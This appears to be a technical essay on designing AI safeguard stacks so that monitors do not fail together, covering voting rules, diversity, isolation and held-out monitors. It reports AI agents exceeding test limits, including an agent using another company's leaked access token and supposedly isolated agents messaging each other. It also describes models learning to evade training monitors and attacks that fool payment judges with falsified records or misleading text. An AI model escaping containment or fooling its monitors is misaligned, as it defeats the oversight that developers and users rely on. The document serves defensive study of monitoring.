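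An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked similar but had a different cause. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits, two of them involving an OpenAI model. In one of these, the model used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view, so even agents from different companies weren't fully separate. Security monitoring, which did not depend on the test being cut off from the internet, detected unusual data transfers, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour.

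OpenAI's own tests in July relied on keeping agents separate, and that separation also failed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages.

### What the records leave out

Accident records give little information about how often a dependency does no harm. Anthropic's six runs came from a total of 141,006, which covers every run in which a model could have obtained internet access. Many of those runs had nothing to do with the misconfigured environment, so the ratio of about one in 23,500 may not reflect the actual failure rate. Irregular gives a different figure, fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

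Alpha factors avoid part of this problem. They compare joint failures with single ones, so an analyst needs a full count of single failures but not of the times the equipment worked. In the earlier example with two generators, if plants had reported all three joint failures but only half of the 97 single ones, α₂ would have been 5.8% instead of 3%.

Records of AI incidents have an extreme form of this bias, because they mostly describe cases in which every safeguard failed. When one safeguard misses an action and the next catches it, the public rarely hears about it. Many operators lack this data too. If a stack stops at the first safeguard that blocks an action, the remaining safeguards never evaluate it, and nobody learns whether they would have missed it. An operator can collect this data by running every safeguard on at least a sample of blocked actions and having people check which of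 those actions were harmful.

Disclosure is also uneven. US nuclear plants have a legal duty to report certain events. Irregular, by contrast, declined in early August to say whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Irregular notified the relevant AI companies in late July, but Google didn't confirm its incidents until 18 September. A count of cases made in August would therefore have left out Google's incidents.

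*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, could make the record more complete. It recommends that developers keep evidence of incidents, notify the government and share information publicly. But the practices are voluntary and centre on agents that take significant actions without instruction, so each operator would still decide whether to log ordinary cases where one safeguard missed a problem and a second caught it.

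Investigators know the outcome, which can make one cause look more obvious than it was. They can also disagree about causes even when they accept the same facts. Ariane's inquiry board put much of the blame on the software, but Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, argued that the real fault lay in how engineers had specified the rocket's requirements and designed its computing system as a whole. This disagreement affects the remedy, because a backup with different software might have saved the rocket if the software was at fault, but if the requirements left out Ariane 5's flight path, two teams working from them could have made the same mistake.

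Failures that coincide can also suggest a common cause where there isn't one. On 18 November 2025, an oversized file for a system that detects automated visitors disrupted traffic across the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic. Its engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, went down at the same time. Cloudflare (2025) found that there was no attack and that the status page's failure was a coincidence. If the investigation had stopped early, the record might have wrongly attributed both failures to an attack.

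Even an accurate failure rate becomes less useful as systems change. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), the latest set of US nuclear parameters, uses the most recent 15 years of data. A longer period would include more failures but be less representative of how plants operate now. This compromise works for pumps and generators, which change slowly. But if a developer replaces a judge every three months, and all its users together record four joint failures with another safeguard each year, each version will have about one joint failure, far too few for an estimate. The developer could pool data across versions, as nuclear plants pool theirs, but it would have to assume that each new judge misses much the same cases as the last.

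## Making safeguards fail on different cases

An operator who finds that two safeguards miss the same cases can replace one with a different kind of safeguard. Engineers call this deliberate use of differences diversity. Ideally, the cases that are hard for one safeguard are easy for the other, which can bring the joint miss rate below the product of the two individual miss rates. But some differences between safeguards barely change which cases they miss.

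### Kinds of diversity

The table starts with the shallowest difference and ends with the deepest.

| What differs | Example | What the safeguards may still share | Evidence that joint misses fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One model with two sets of instructions | Base model, training data, evidence | Very little |
| Vendor or lineage | Judges from two companies | Similar training data, evidence | Several tests, mostly small effects |
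| Mechanism | A judge and a rule filter | Evidence, host | Large effect where the rules fit the cases |
| Evidence source | Judges that read different records | Base model, prompt | Large effect, but on one task |
| Quantity checked | One safeguard reads a command, another counts the files it deletes | Assumptions about what is harmful | Long engineering practice, few measurements |

Giving the same model a second prompt takes little work, but it leaves the two safeguards with the most in common. If the model doesn't know that a command deletes backups, rewording the instructions won't help unless the new wording mentions the command. Prompts can still matter a great deal. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found that a small Llama model approved 6 of 20 plainly fraudulent payments under one prompt, and none under another that made it compare each payment with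 the records field by field. Zanolini then gave the better prompt to every model, so the result doesn't show whether two prompts would make one model miss different cases.

In earlier tests, changing the vendor usually reduced the correlation between errors only slightly. Zanolini's results are similar. When attackers tried to mislead pairs of payment monitors, how often two monitors erred together was correlated with whether they read the same record (a rank correlation of 0.70), but almost not at all with whether they ran the same family of models (0.01).

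There is better evidence for using different mechanisms, since Yang's rule layer and judges showed almost no correlation in the main test, though the benefit shrank on cases the rules weren't written for. Different mechanisms can also guard against different harms, in which case neither backs up the other. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter on a robot's movements can't tell when handing someone a knife is dangerous, while a model that reasons about the situation can't react in time to prevent a collision. A robot may need both safeguards.

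The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a graded scheme for this kind of diversity, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory set out in 2010. Strategy A combines fundamentally different technologies, such as analogue and digital equipment. Strategy B combines distinct digital approaches, such as general-purpose microprocessors and chips wired for a particular task. Strategy C combines variants of one approach, such as two designs of microprocessor. Each strategy also adds other differences, such as in the signals the equipment uses. A judge paired with a rule filter resembles strategy A, and two judges from different companies resemble strategy C. The laboratory based the grades on industrial practice and expert knowledge, so they don't measure how many joint failures each strategy prevents.

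Safeguards are even less likely to fail on the same cases if they check different quantities. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes nuclear protection systems whose channels measure different physical variables, such as temperature, pressure and flow. A design error in the temperature channel then need not affect the pressure channel. An operator of an AI agent could similarly have one safeguard read each command before it runs and another stop the agent once it has deleted more than a set number of files. A harmful command that passes the first check could still trigger the second.

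Experience with diverse systems is encouraging. Littlewood and Rushby report that Airbus flight controls had flown for many years with apparently no critical failure in the parts that used diverse software. A 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia, did involve faulty software on an Airbus A330, but that software processed sensor data and had no diverse backup, and diversity later in the system could not correct the bad data. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) concludes that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but that it is hard to show how much diversity helps in any particular case.

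### Listing the sets that may fail together

In a stack, one objection stops an action. If an attacker can easily trick one of many judges into objecting, the stack can become unusable, so some operators let the judges vote instead. They then have to choose which combinations of approvals are enough. A simple count treats all the voters as interchangeable, even if half of them read the same forged document.

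Zanolini borrows an alternative from distributed computing. The operator lists every set of voters that one attack or fault could mislead together. An action goes ahead only if the voters who approve it don't all belong to a single listed set. If the list is complete, at least one of the approving voters must be right.

Suppose nine judges check payments. They come from three model families, and the three judges in each family each read a different record: the invoice, the company's own record of the vendor, or the vendor's website. An attacker can mislead one family and falsify one record at the same time. Here the attacker has misled family A and falsified the vendor record:

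| | Invoice | Vendor record | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Family B | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Family C | Right | Wrong | Right |

Family A has three judges, and two more judges read the falsified record, so five of the nine are wrong and a majority vote gives the wrong result. The list contains nine sets, each made up of the judges in one row and one column. If the five wrong judges approve a fraud, the payment doesn't go ahead, because all five belong to one listed set. If the attacker instead makes them block a correct payment, the other four still approve it, and the payment goes through because no listed set contains all four.

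Giving some judges more weight can't solve the problem. Each judge belongs to five of the nine listed sets, so a listed set holds 5/9 of the total weight on average, and at least one set holds 5/9 or more. To stop that set from approving a fraud by itself, approval must require more than 5/9 of the weight. But if the attacker makes the same set block a correct payment, the remaining judges hold at most 4/9 and can't approve it.

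The advantage depends on the size of the grid. With four families and four records, one bad family and one bad record would mislead only 7 of 16 judges, so an ordinary majority would be right.

An attack that makes judges block correct payments may not be able to make them approve fraudulent ones. Zanolini therefore keeps two lists, one of sets of judges that may wrongly approve and another of sets that may wrongly block. A voting rule can withstand every listed attack only if combining any set from the first list with any set from the second always leaves out at least one judge.

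To see why, suppose there are only three voters. One language model reads the invoice, another reads the website, and a rule engine compares the payment with the vendor record. If a misleading text makes both models block a correct payment, only the engine approves it. If someone falsifies the vendor record, only the engine approves a fraud. The votes are identical, so any rule for combining them must either block the correct payment or let the fraud through. If the website offers data in a form that an engine can compare, a second rule engine can replace the model that reads it. A majority vote then handles both cases, because the correct payment gets two approvals despite the misleading text and the fraud gets only one from a single falsified record.

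### A test on payment approvals

Zanolini tried these rules on invented payments. Twelve monitors checked each payment, one for each pairing of four small open models (from Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba and Google) with the three records in the example. Each monitor read its record and the paying agent's written justification. The attacks either falsified a record or placed misleading text in a record or the justification. Zanolini counted a monitor as fooled by an attack if it misjudged at least half of the payments used to test that attack.

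A pilot with 2,200 cases began with a single list of monitor sets for both kinds of error, wrongly blocking a payment and approving a fraud. Two of the sets together contained all twelve monitors, so it seemed that no rule could work. But both sets wrongly blocked payments, and neither could approve a fraud. Zanolini therefore separated the two kinds of error, fixed new predictions and pass criteria before collecting more data (preregistration), and tested the predictions on 6,560 new cases.

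Whenever an attack led monitors to approve fraud, all the monitors it fooled read the same record. This is partly due to the design, since a falsified invoice can't mislead a monitor that never reads the invoice. But all the monitors read the justification, so misleading text there could have fooled readers of all three records at once, and it hardly ever worked. While developing these attacks, Zanolini never got a monitor to approve more than 8.3% of the frauds.

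How often monitors wrongly blocked correct payments depended on how easily each model could be misled. Zanolini tested 38 misleading justifications, each developed against one or two model families. All 38 made Mistral's model block at least half of the correct payments they targeted, whichever family they were developed against. With each family's three monitors pooled, Alibaba's model was vulnerable to 17, Meta's to 9 and Google's to none. When Zanolini hid the justification from the monitors, these attacks had almost no effect.

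That pattern doesn't mean that monitors from the same family always blocked payments together. For errors of this kind, sharing a record mattered more than sharing a family, the opposite of what Zanolini had predicted. An attack on one family often misled others, so family was a poor guide to which monitors would fail together.

Because fraud entered through one record at a time, Zanolini's rule for the twelve monitors was to approve a payment if the monitors that approved it read at least two different records. The table compares this rule with several voting rules, using attacks that Zanolini had not used to tune them. Most of the correct payments were under attack, so the blocking rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use.

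| Rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals from two records | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Vote weighted by accuracy | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Any 5 of 12 approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Majority (7 of 12) | 0% | 57.1% |
| All 12 approve | 0% | 99.3% |

The weighted vote was the best of the vote-counting rules that Zanolini selected on the tuning data, but it blocked about eight times as many correct payments as the two-record rule at the same rate of approved frauds. The 95% interval for the difference is 3.3 to 9.8 percentage points. The gap was smaller, between 3.6 and 5.3 points, when Zanolini tuned the rules without the attacks developed against one of the families and then tested them on those attacks. In three of these four comparisons, the gap was below the 5 points that Zanolini had set in advance as the minimum useful improvement.

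The two-record rule also has little margin for ordinary mistakes. If a falsified invoice fools its readers and one reader of another record makes a mistake, the fraud goes through. This explains the 0.1% of frauds that the rule approved. A stricter version requires, for each record, at least two approvals from readers of other records. It approved no frauds but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

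#### Where the rule failed

The preregistered worst-case test failed. One misleading justification made ten of the twelve monitors block correct payments. The other two, which both read the invoice, still approved them. A falsified invoice could make the same two monitors approve a fraud, so no rule based on the twelve verdicts could handle both attacks. Zanolini treated this as a negative result for the worst-case claim, as agreed beforehand.

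Adding a rule engine as a thirteenth monitor restored the condition. The engine compares a payment's fields with the vendor record, so text in the justification has no effect on it. Under the attack that had defeated the twelve monitors, two invoice readers and the engine approved the correct payments, so the approvals came from two records. The condition held in every resample of the data. Zanolini had planned this group of thirteen before the test, rather than adding the engine in response to the failure.

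The engine can still err if someone falsifies the vendor record. If an attacker falsified one record and also misled every language model into blocking, the system would need three engines on three independent records, so that two engines could still approve. Records that all draw on the same upstream data would count as one.

#### Stronger models

Zanolini also ran 340 of the pilot's cases on larger models, though without preregistering the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from three different companies, agreed with each other on every case, across 1,020 checks in total. They were wrong in every case where someone had falsified the record they were reading, and in no others. Using three of the strongest models available therefore gave no more protection against a falsified invoice than using one of them, as long as all three read that invoice.

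The models differed more in how easily an attack could make them block correct payments. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, blocked 45% of the correct payments targeted with misleading justifications, while Opus, Astra and Gemini 4 Argon blocked none. These attacks were developed against the small models. Zanolini then tailored attacks to Opus, and the strongest changed none of 640 verdicts, though a more determined attacker might do better.

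Opus also blocked 30% of correct payments when the invoice showed an apparent sign of tampering, whereas Astra, Argon and DeepSeek blocked none. Zanolini illustrates how the two-record rule would block fewer correct payments. In the example, a rule engine approves a correct payment and two judges, each reading a different record, independently refuse 30% of the time. At least one judge approves in 91% of cases, which is enough for the two-record rule. Requiring all three approvals would let only 49% of correct payments through.

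The misleading texts didn't affect Opus and Astra, and for these models several ordinary votes did as well as the two-record rule. Counting records helped mainly when a text could mislead some models, but not others, into blocking.

The experiment used one kind of payment, with three records that each contained everything a monitor needed. Few real decisions come with evidence like this. Zanolini also concedes that if all three records were structured tables, three rule engines could do the job without language models. Models are more useful where a check involves reading an e-mail or judging whether a code change matches its purpose, but in those cases it may be harder to find two independent records of the truth.

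### A second safeguard simple enough to be faultless

A rule engine that compares two account numbers is useful partly because it is simple. Littlewood and Rushby showed that simplicity can also justify multiplying probabilities, which is normally unsafe when the same cases may be hard for both safeguards.

They developed the idea from the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, so its target was to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The backup is much simpler and doesn't depend on software. An assessor might believe, without being certain, that its design contains no dangerous faults.

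Let *p* be the probability that the first safeguard misses a case, and let *q* be the probability that the second is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one case it would miss. The bound is

P(both miss) ≤ *p* · *q*.

Both safeguards can miss a case only if the first misses it and the second is imperfect, meaning it has a fault somewhere. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect second safeguard misses everything the first one misses. They can then multiply the probability that the first safeguard misses the case by the probability that the second is imperfect, because the two events are independent. Perfection is a property of the second safeguard as a whole and doesn't vary from case to case, so learning that the current case is hard doesn't change the probability that the second safeguard has a fault.

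The second number in this product is not a miss rate. The joint miss rate of two ordinary safeguards depends on their individual miss rates and on whether the same cases are hard for both. A perfect safeguard has no hard cases, so there is no overlap to account for.

Suppose the first safeguard fails once in a thousand demands and assessors give the second a 1% chance of being imperfect. The joint failure probability is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Showing this with 99% confidence by testing the whole system would take about 460,000 tests without a failure. But the assessors need strong grounds for the 1% figure, such as a mathematical proof that the design prevents the harm, a careful review of the proof's assumptions, and tests without failures, since a single failure would show that the safeguard is imperfect.

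#### Conditions for using the bound

The derivation takes *p* and *q* as known. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) describes this as a result about chance in the world, which leaves out uncertainty about the two numbers. In practice, assessors must estimate both, and the same doubt may affect both estimates. If the first safeguard fails in a way that suggests its designers misunderstood the danger, assessors should also become less confident in the second.

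Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability *C* for faults common to both safeguards, such as a shared sensor or a mistaken safety requirement. They assume that any such fault defeats the system every time, which gives

P(both miss) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) · *p* · *q*.

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C* in a well-analysed system, based on limits that British nuclear assessors place on such claims. In the example, this doubles the bound to about two in 100,000. Improving either safeguard further can't bring the bound below one in 100,000.

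The same calculation can apply to an AI agent. Suppose a judge misses 5% of harmful deletions, and a small program refuses any deletion outside one temporary folder. If the program has a 2% chance of containing a fault, the bound is 0.1%. But if there is also a 0.5% chance that the basic assumption is wrong, perhaps because people keep important files in that folder, the bound rises to about 0.6%. The operator would then gain more by checking what people store in the folder than by buying a better judge.

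The 0.1% is an average over two possibilities. The program will probably stop every harmful deletion, but if it has a fault, the operator may be relying on a judge that misses 5% of them. Running the program longer doesn't average these possibilities out, because a fault remains until someone fixes it.

Deliberate attacks weaken the bound further. An attacker who finds a fault in the program can search for cases that exploit it and also fool the judge. The chance that the judge misses a case then depends on whether the program has a fault, so the operator can no longer multiply the two probabilities. But if nothing else can defeat both safeguards, the probability that a harmful deletion gets through is still at most 2%, the chance that the program is faulty.

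*Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a second safeguard that is only "quasi-perfect".

### Runtime assurance for AI

In a technique called runtime assurance, engineers add a simple second safeguard that they can verify. While the system is running, this safeguard checks what a more complex component proposes to do and overrides it if necessary. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this for AI because developers don't understand the inner workings of trained models well enough to show that the models are free of dangerous faults.

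Their simplest example is an unmanned aircraft that must stay within a certain region. An AI system can fly it while conventional navigation software checks its position and takes over if it approaches the boundary. The software doesn't need AI to locate the aircraft, so engineers can assess it by established methods. If they can make the software simple enough, Littlewood and Rushby's bound may apply.

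Making safeguards fail on different cases is harder in self-driving cars. A conventional program can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit a known obstacle, but it may depend on the car's AI to detect obstacles. If the AI doesn't detect a pedestrian, the program will approve a path through them. This can happen even if the program has been verified, because it relies on the same evidence as the system it guards.

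*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this for one part of the task. Its safety layer detects obstacles with a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm instead of a trained model. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance *x* that is at least *kx* + *b* tall, where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the algorithm's settings. This minimum height increases with distance, which limits how fast the car can safely drive. The guarantee covers whether an obstacle exists but not what it is. An earlier version of the design could respond only by stopping the car.

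To make the system less cautious, Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use some of the AI's output, which safety standards normally forbid. For example, knowing the lane boundaries can help the safety layer decide which obstacles matter. They treat lane detection as independent of obstacle detection because neither uses the other's output. This doesn't guarantee statistical independence, since both use the same sensors and one sensor fault could affect both.

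Other safeguards can catch problems before a verified guard has to act. Bloomfield and Rushby describe nuclear plants with a control system that runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system that keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system that engineers have verified to a much higher standard. The limitation system differs from the control system in design and purpose, but nobody has to prove that the two fail independently, because the safety case relies on the shutdown system. The limitation system's main benefit is fewer expensive emergency shutdowns. An operator of AI agents could likewise use diverse judges to catch most problems early and a simple hard limit to stop the rest.

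Many tasks given to language models can't be checked by an ordinary program. Such a program can check that a payment matches an invoice, but not that an essay contains no harmful advice. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) accepts that checking such work will often take more AI, and asks that these checkers be diverse and "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". An operator who relies on such a checker can't claim that it is perfect, and has to measure how often it misses the same cases as the other safeguards.

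### Choosing the next safeguard

Yang's test showed that a safeguard's miss rate when tested alone does not reliably predict how much it adds to a stack. The operator should therefore run each candidate on the harmful cases that the existing stack misses and choose the one that catches the most.

Suppose a stack misses 40 of 1,000 harmful cases, and the operator is considering three additions.

| Candidate | Misses among all 1,000 cases | Joint misses removed | Joint misses left |
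|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from another company | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Rule filter | 400 | 30 | 10 |
| Second rule filter | 450 | 25 | 15 |

Tested alone, the judge is by far the most accurate, missing only 5% of cases. But the stack also misses 30 of the 50 cases the judge misses. The first rule filter misses 40% of all cases, yet it catches three times as many of the stack's misses as the judge does, so it is the better choice if its false alarms are acceptable.

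After adding the filter, the operator should count again before choosing another safeguard. Ten cases still get past the stack. If the two filters use similar rules, the second might catch only 3 of these 10, while the judge might catch 6. The judge would then be the better addition, even though it came last in the first comparison.

The operator should weight the cases by how common and how harmful they are, but should also look at each type of attack separately, because averages can hide a safeguard's main contribution. In Zanolini's test, adding the rule engine reduced the share of correct payments blocked by the two-record rule only slightly, from 0.9% to 0.6%, but it also defeated the one attack that no rule based on the other twelve monitors could have withstood.

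With only 40 missed cases to compare, a candidate can come first by luck, especially if the operator tries many candidates. The operator should test the winner on new harmful cases before relying on the improvement. Because the stack misses only 4% of harmful cases, finding another 40 that it misses would take about 1,000 new ones.

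## Keeping failures and influence from spreading

Diversity makes it less likely that one case defeats several safeguards, while separation limits how far a fault or a misleading message can spread. If two identical diesel generators are in different buildings, a flood in one building leaves the other generator running, but a design flaw could stop both. A generator and a battery work in different ways, but neither helps if both feed the same switchboard and it burns out. Bloomfield and Rushby list partitioning and diversity as distinct principles for high-risk AI systems, alongside external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms.

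In engineering, a failure domain is everything that one fault can disable or corrupt at once. To separate the safeguards in a stack, an operator has to ensure that no failure domain contains all of them. Using separate servers and accounts is the obvious place to start, but faults and influence also spread through the information safeguards receive, their training, and the people who run them.

### Servers, accounts and updates

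In the invented stack with a rule filter, two judges and a human reviewer, the filter and judge A run on one server, and all three automated safeguards use one service account. The company could move judge A to its own server and give each safeguard a separate account with only the permissions it needs. A stolen password would then disable one safeguard instead of three. With the fault tree's probabilities, these changes would lower the chance that a harmful action runs from about 0.51% to 0.41%. About three quarters of the remaining risk would come from the judges' shared training data and design team and from the shared log, which these changes don't affect.

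The company also has to separate the agent from the safeguards. In their paper on robots, Kim and colleagues argue that a robot must have no way to bypass its safety layer when it acts, and that engineers must be able to verify and update this layer independently. For an agent that works on servers, the company can keep the server passwords in a gateway, a small program that runs an action only after the safeguards approve it. An agent with its own passwords could skip the safeguards. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a possible weakness of this kind in 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI's Codex agents might have been able to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

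OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several boundaries around models in training. Sandboxes restrict what a model can do, virtual machines isolate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company has also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds all the time. To test the boundaries, OpenAI has its strongest models try to reach the internet, break out, or contact agents they should be isolated from.

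Such a test finds only the gaps that current models can find. An operator can also withdraw one account at a time in a test copy of the system and check that exactly one safeguard stops. The operator should then repeat the test with wrong answers instead of no answers, since that kind of fault made the AWS support site fail.

Partitioning limits how many users one fault affects. For example, a company might run eight copies of a judge on eight servers, and one agent might submit an action that crashes any copy that reads it. If every copy serves every agent, and the system retries the action on another copy after each crash, all eight copies crash. If the company instead divides the servers into four pairs and assigns each agent to one pair, only a quarter of the agents lose their judge.

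Eight servers can also form 28 pairs. If the company spreads its agents evenly over all 28 and two servers fail, one agent in 28 (3.6%) loses both its servers. Another 43% lose one server and carry on with the other. Cloud engineers call this shuffle sharding. It helps with crashes but not with misjudgements, because identical copies make the same ones.

An update can spread a failure to every partition at once. Cloudflare has hundreds of data centres, but some changes to its settings used to reach all of them almost instantly. InfoQ (2026) traces two outages in late 2025 to such changes, which Cloudflare had made to improve security or bot detection. The second affected about 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. In response, Cloudflare began releasing changes to settings in phases, with checks at each stage and an automatic return to the previous version if something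 goes wrong. It finished this work in 2026 and says the new process would have prevented both outages.

Judges need staged updates too, but a faulty judge is harder to notice than a faulty settings file because a wrong approval produces no error message, so the operator has to run known harmful cases through the new version at each stage. Updating the two judges at different times also leaves one unchanged while the operator checks the other.

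A shared specification, such as a written policy that leaves backups off the list of protected data, passes through all of these boundaries.

### When a safeguard gives no answer

A safeguard fails closed if the system blocks actions while the safeguard is unreachable, and fails open if the system lets them run. The better choice depends partly on how well the operator has separated the safeguards.

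Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful actions, independently of one another, and each safeguard's network connection fails 0.5% of the time. The safeguards may share one network, or each may use its own.

| Design | Harmful actions that run | Harmless actions blocked by outages |
|---|---|---|
| One network, fail open | 0.60% | 0% |
| One network, fail closed | 0.10% | 0.5% |
| Separate networks, fail open | 0.11% | 0% |
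| Separate networks, fail closed | 0.10% | 1.5% |

When all three safeguards share one network, failing open makes harm six times as likely, because a single outage removes all of them. Failing open adds little risk on separate networks, since the other two safeguards usually still work when one network goes down. Failing closed on separate networks blocks more harmless work than any other setup, because an outage on any of the three is enough to stop an action.

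These figures apply only if outages happen at random. An attacker may be able to cause one, for example by submitting an action so long that every judge times out. If the judges fail open, the attacker succeeds every time. An operator can make the stack fail closed for irreversible actions, such as deleting data or sending money, and fail open for the rest.

Failing open can make sense when blocking does more damage than missing a threat. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes Cloudflare's plan to replace "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" with fail-open handling in cases such as a corrupt configuration file. For a company that carries its customers' web traffic, letting some unwanted visitors through for a while is usually less harmful than blocking everyone.

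OpenAI chose the opposite default for its own models. According to Help Net Security, when a monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so an activity could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. That may be soon enough to stop a long intrusion but too late to prevent a deletion.

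Automation can shorten the delay. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The guidelines include an alert system that can pause a training run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

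If a monitor stops an agent by sending it a message, a network fault can block the message and leave the agent running. A safer design gives the gateway permission to run the agent's actions for only one minute at a time, and the monitor has to keep renewing that permission. If the monitor crashes or loses its connection, the permission expires and the agent's actions stop. The operator can verify this by disconnecting the monitor in a test copy of the system and timing how long actions continue.

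Engineers still need emergency access when their normal tools fail, and Cloudflare revised its "break glass" procedures for this after the outages. But an emergency account that works in every partition can undo the separation between them, so it needs at least as much protection as the safeguards.

### Evidence before the author's account

Forensic scientists developed sequential unmasking to control what an analyst knows at each step. A DNA sample from a crime scene may be degraded or contain material from several people, which leaves some of its signals ambiguous. An analyst who has already seen the suspect's profile may interpret an ambiguous signal as a match. Under sequential unmasking, the analyst first interprets the crime-scene sample and records the result, and only then sees the suspect's profile. Facts irrelevant to the analysis, such as a confession, stay hidden. Some versions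 let the analyst revise the first interpretation, but require a record of what changed and why.

In the fingerprint experiment, the instruction to ignore the background story failed because it relied on people's ability to disregard what they knew. The procedure does not rely on that ability.

An AI judge needs two separate requests if it is to reach a verdict before seeing the agent's explanation. A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes a verdict, so putting the evidence first in a single prompt doesn't hide the explanation that follows. The first request contains the user's instructions, the proposed action and the raw log. The system stores the first verdict where neither the judge nor the agent can change it. The second request adds the agent's explanation, and the judge may then give a revised verdict. If the judge changes from approving to blocking, the system can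 block the action at once. If it changes from blocking to approving, the system can refer the case to a human, who also reads the log before the explanation. When there are two judges, neither should see the other's verdict before recording its own.

Raw evidence can still carry the agent's influence if the agent selects it. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Solutions & Mitigations* recommends that a checker reconstruct the context independently. For example, a judge reviewing a payment would look up the supplier's account number in the company's records instead of accepting a copy from the agent. The evidence can also contain the agent's own words, such as when the agent has named a file "old copies, safe to delete". The system can replace such names with neutral labels for the first verdict.

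Evidence-first review depends on an accurate and complete log. OpenAI recommends write-once storage for records of what agents do, according to The Indian Express. Such storage prevents anyone from altering an entry later, deliberately or by accident, but it can't restore an event the software never recorded. To catch such gaps, the operator needs a second record from another source.

The operator can check that the first verdict is blind by swapping the agent's explanations between cases. If first verdicts then change more often than they do on plain reruns, the explanation is reaching the judge by some other path. Comparing the first and second verdicts shows how the explanation affects the judge's decision once the judge sees it. The operator should compare them on harmless actions as well as harmful ones, because honest explanations may correct many false alarms.

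A shared base model gets through this boundary, since two judges can pass all these checks and still have the same blind spots.

### Monitors kept out of training

When developers reward a model for satisfying a monitor, the model can learn to avoid what the monitor detects while keeping the behaviour they wanted to remove. The monitor's approval is then weak evidence that training worked.

One response is to train the agent with one monitor and check the result with another. The developer rewards the agent according to the training monitor's verdicts. The held-out monitor examines a sample of the agent's work, and nobody uses its verdicts as rewards or to select training examples. Ideally, it has a different base model and uses different evidence from the training monitor.

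Comparing the two monitors helps show what the agent has learned. Suppose that during training the share of work the training monitor flags falls from 8% to 1%, while the share the held-out monitor flags falls only from 8% to 6%. Much of the apparent improvement probably comes from the agent learning to get past the training monitor. If both shares fall to 1%, the behaviour may really have improved, or the monitors may have the same blind spots. To find out which, people have to examine a random sample of the work that neither monitor flagged.

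A developer can unintentionally make a held-out monitor part of training. Suppose 20 versions of an agent all misbehave in 5% of tasks, and a perfectly accurate monitor checks 200 tasks for each version. By chance, the best-looking version will typically have about five flagged tasks, or 2.5%, although it is no better than the others. A developer who releases that version because of its score has used the monitor for selection, and will believe the agent misbehaves half as often as it does. Checking the chosen version on fresh tasks corrects the estimate, provided the developer doesn't reuse those tasks in the next round of selection.

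Developers also have to act on what a held-out monitor finds, and doing so can pass information back into training. If an alert reveals a training task that rewards cheating, they can pause the run and repair the task without penalising the text that triggered the alert. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend cleaning training data with AI agents and manual review, but also adjusting graders to penalise models that try to exploit their tests.

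OpenAI applies a similar separation to a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. The Indian Express reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, the automated graders that score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning should not see this text. Monitors may still read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the text is worth protecting because it may contain things that training rewards a model for keeping out of its output, such as an intention to misbehave. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how companies use finished models.

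A developer can test the rule by placing a unique string in the chain of thought of some training attempts, then searching for that string in everything the graders receive. The search would catch a grader that receives the chain of thought by mistake, but would miss a summary of it that leaves the string out.

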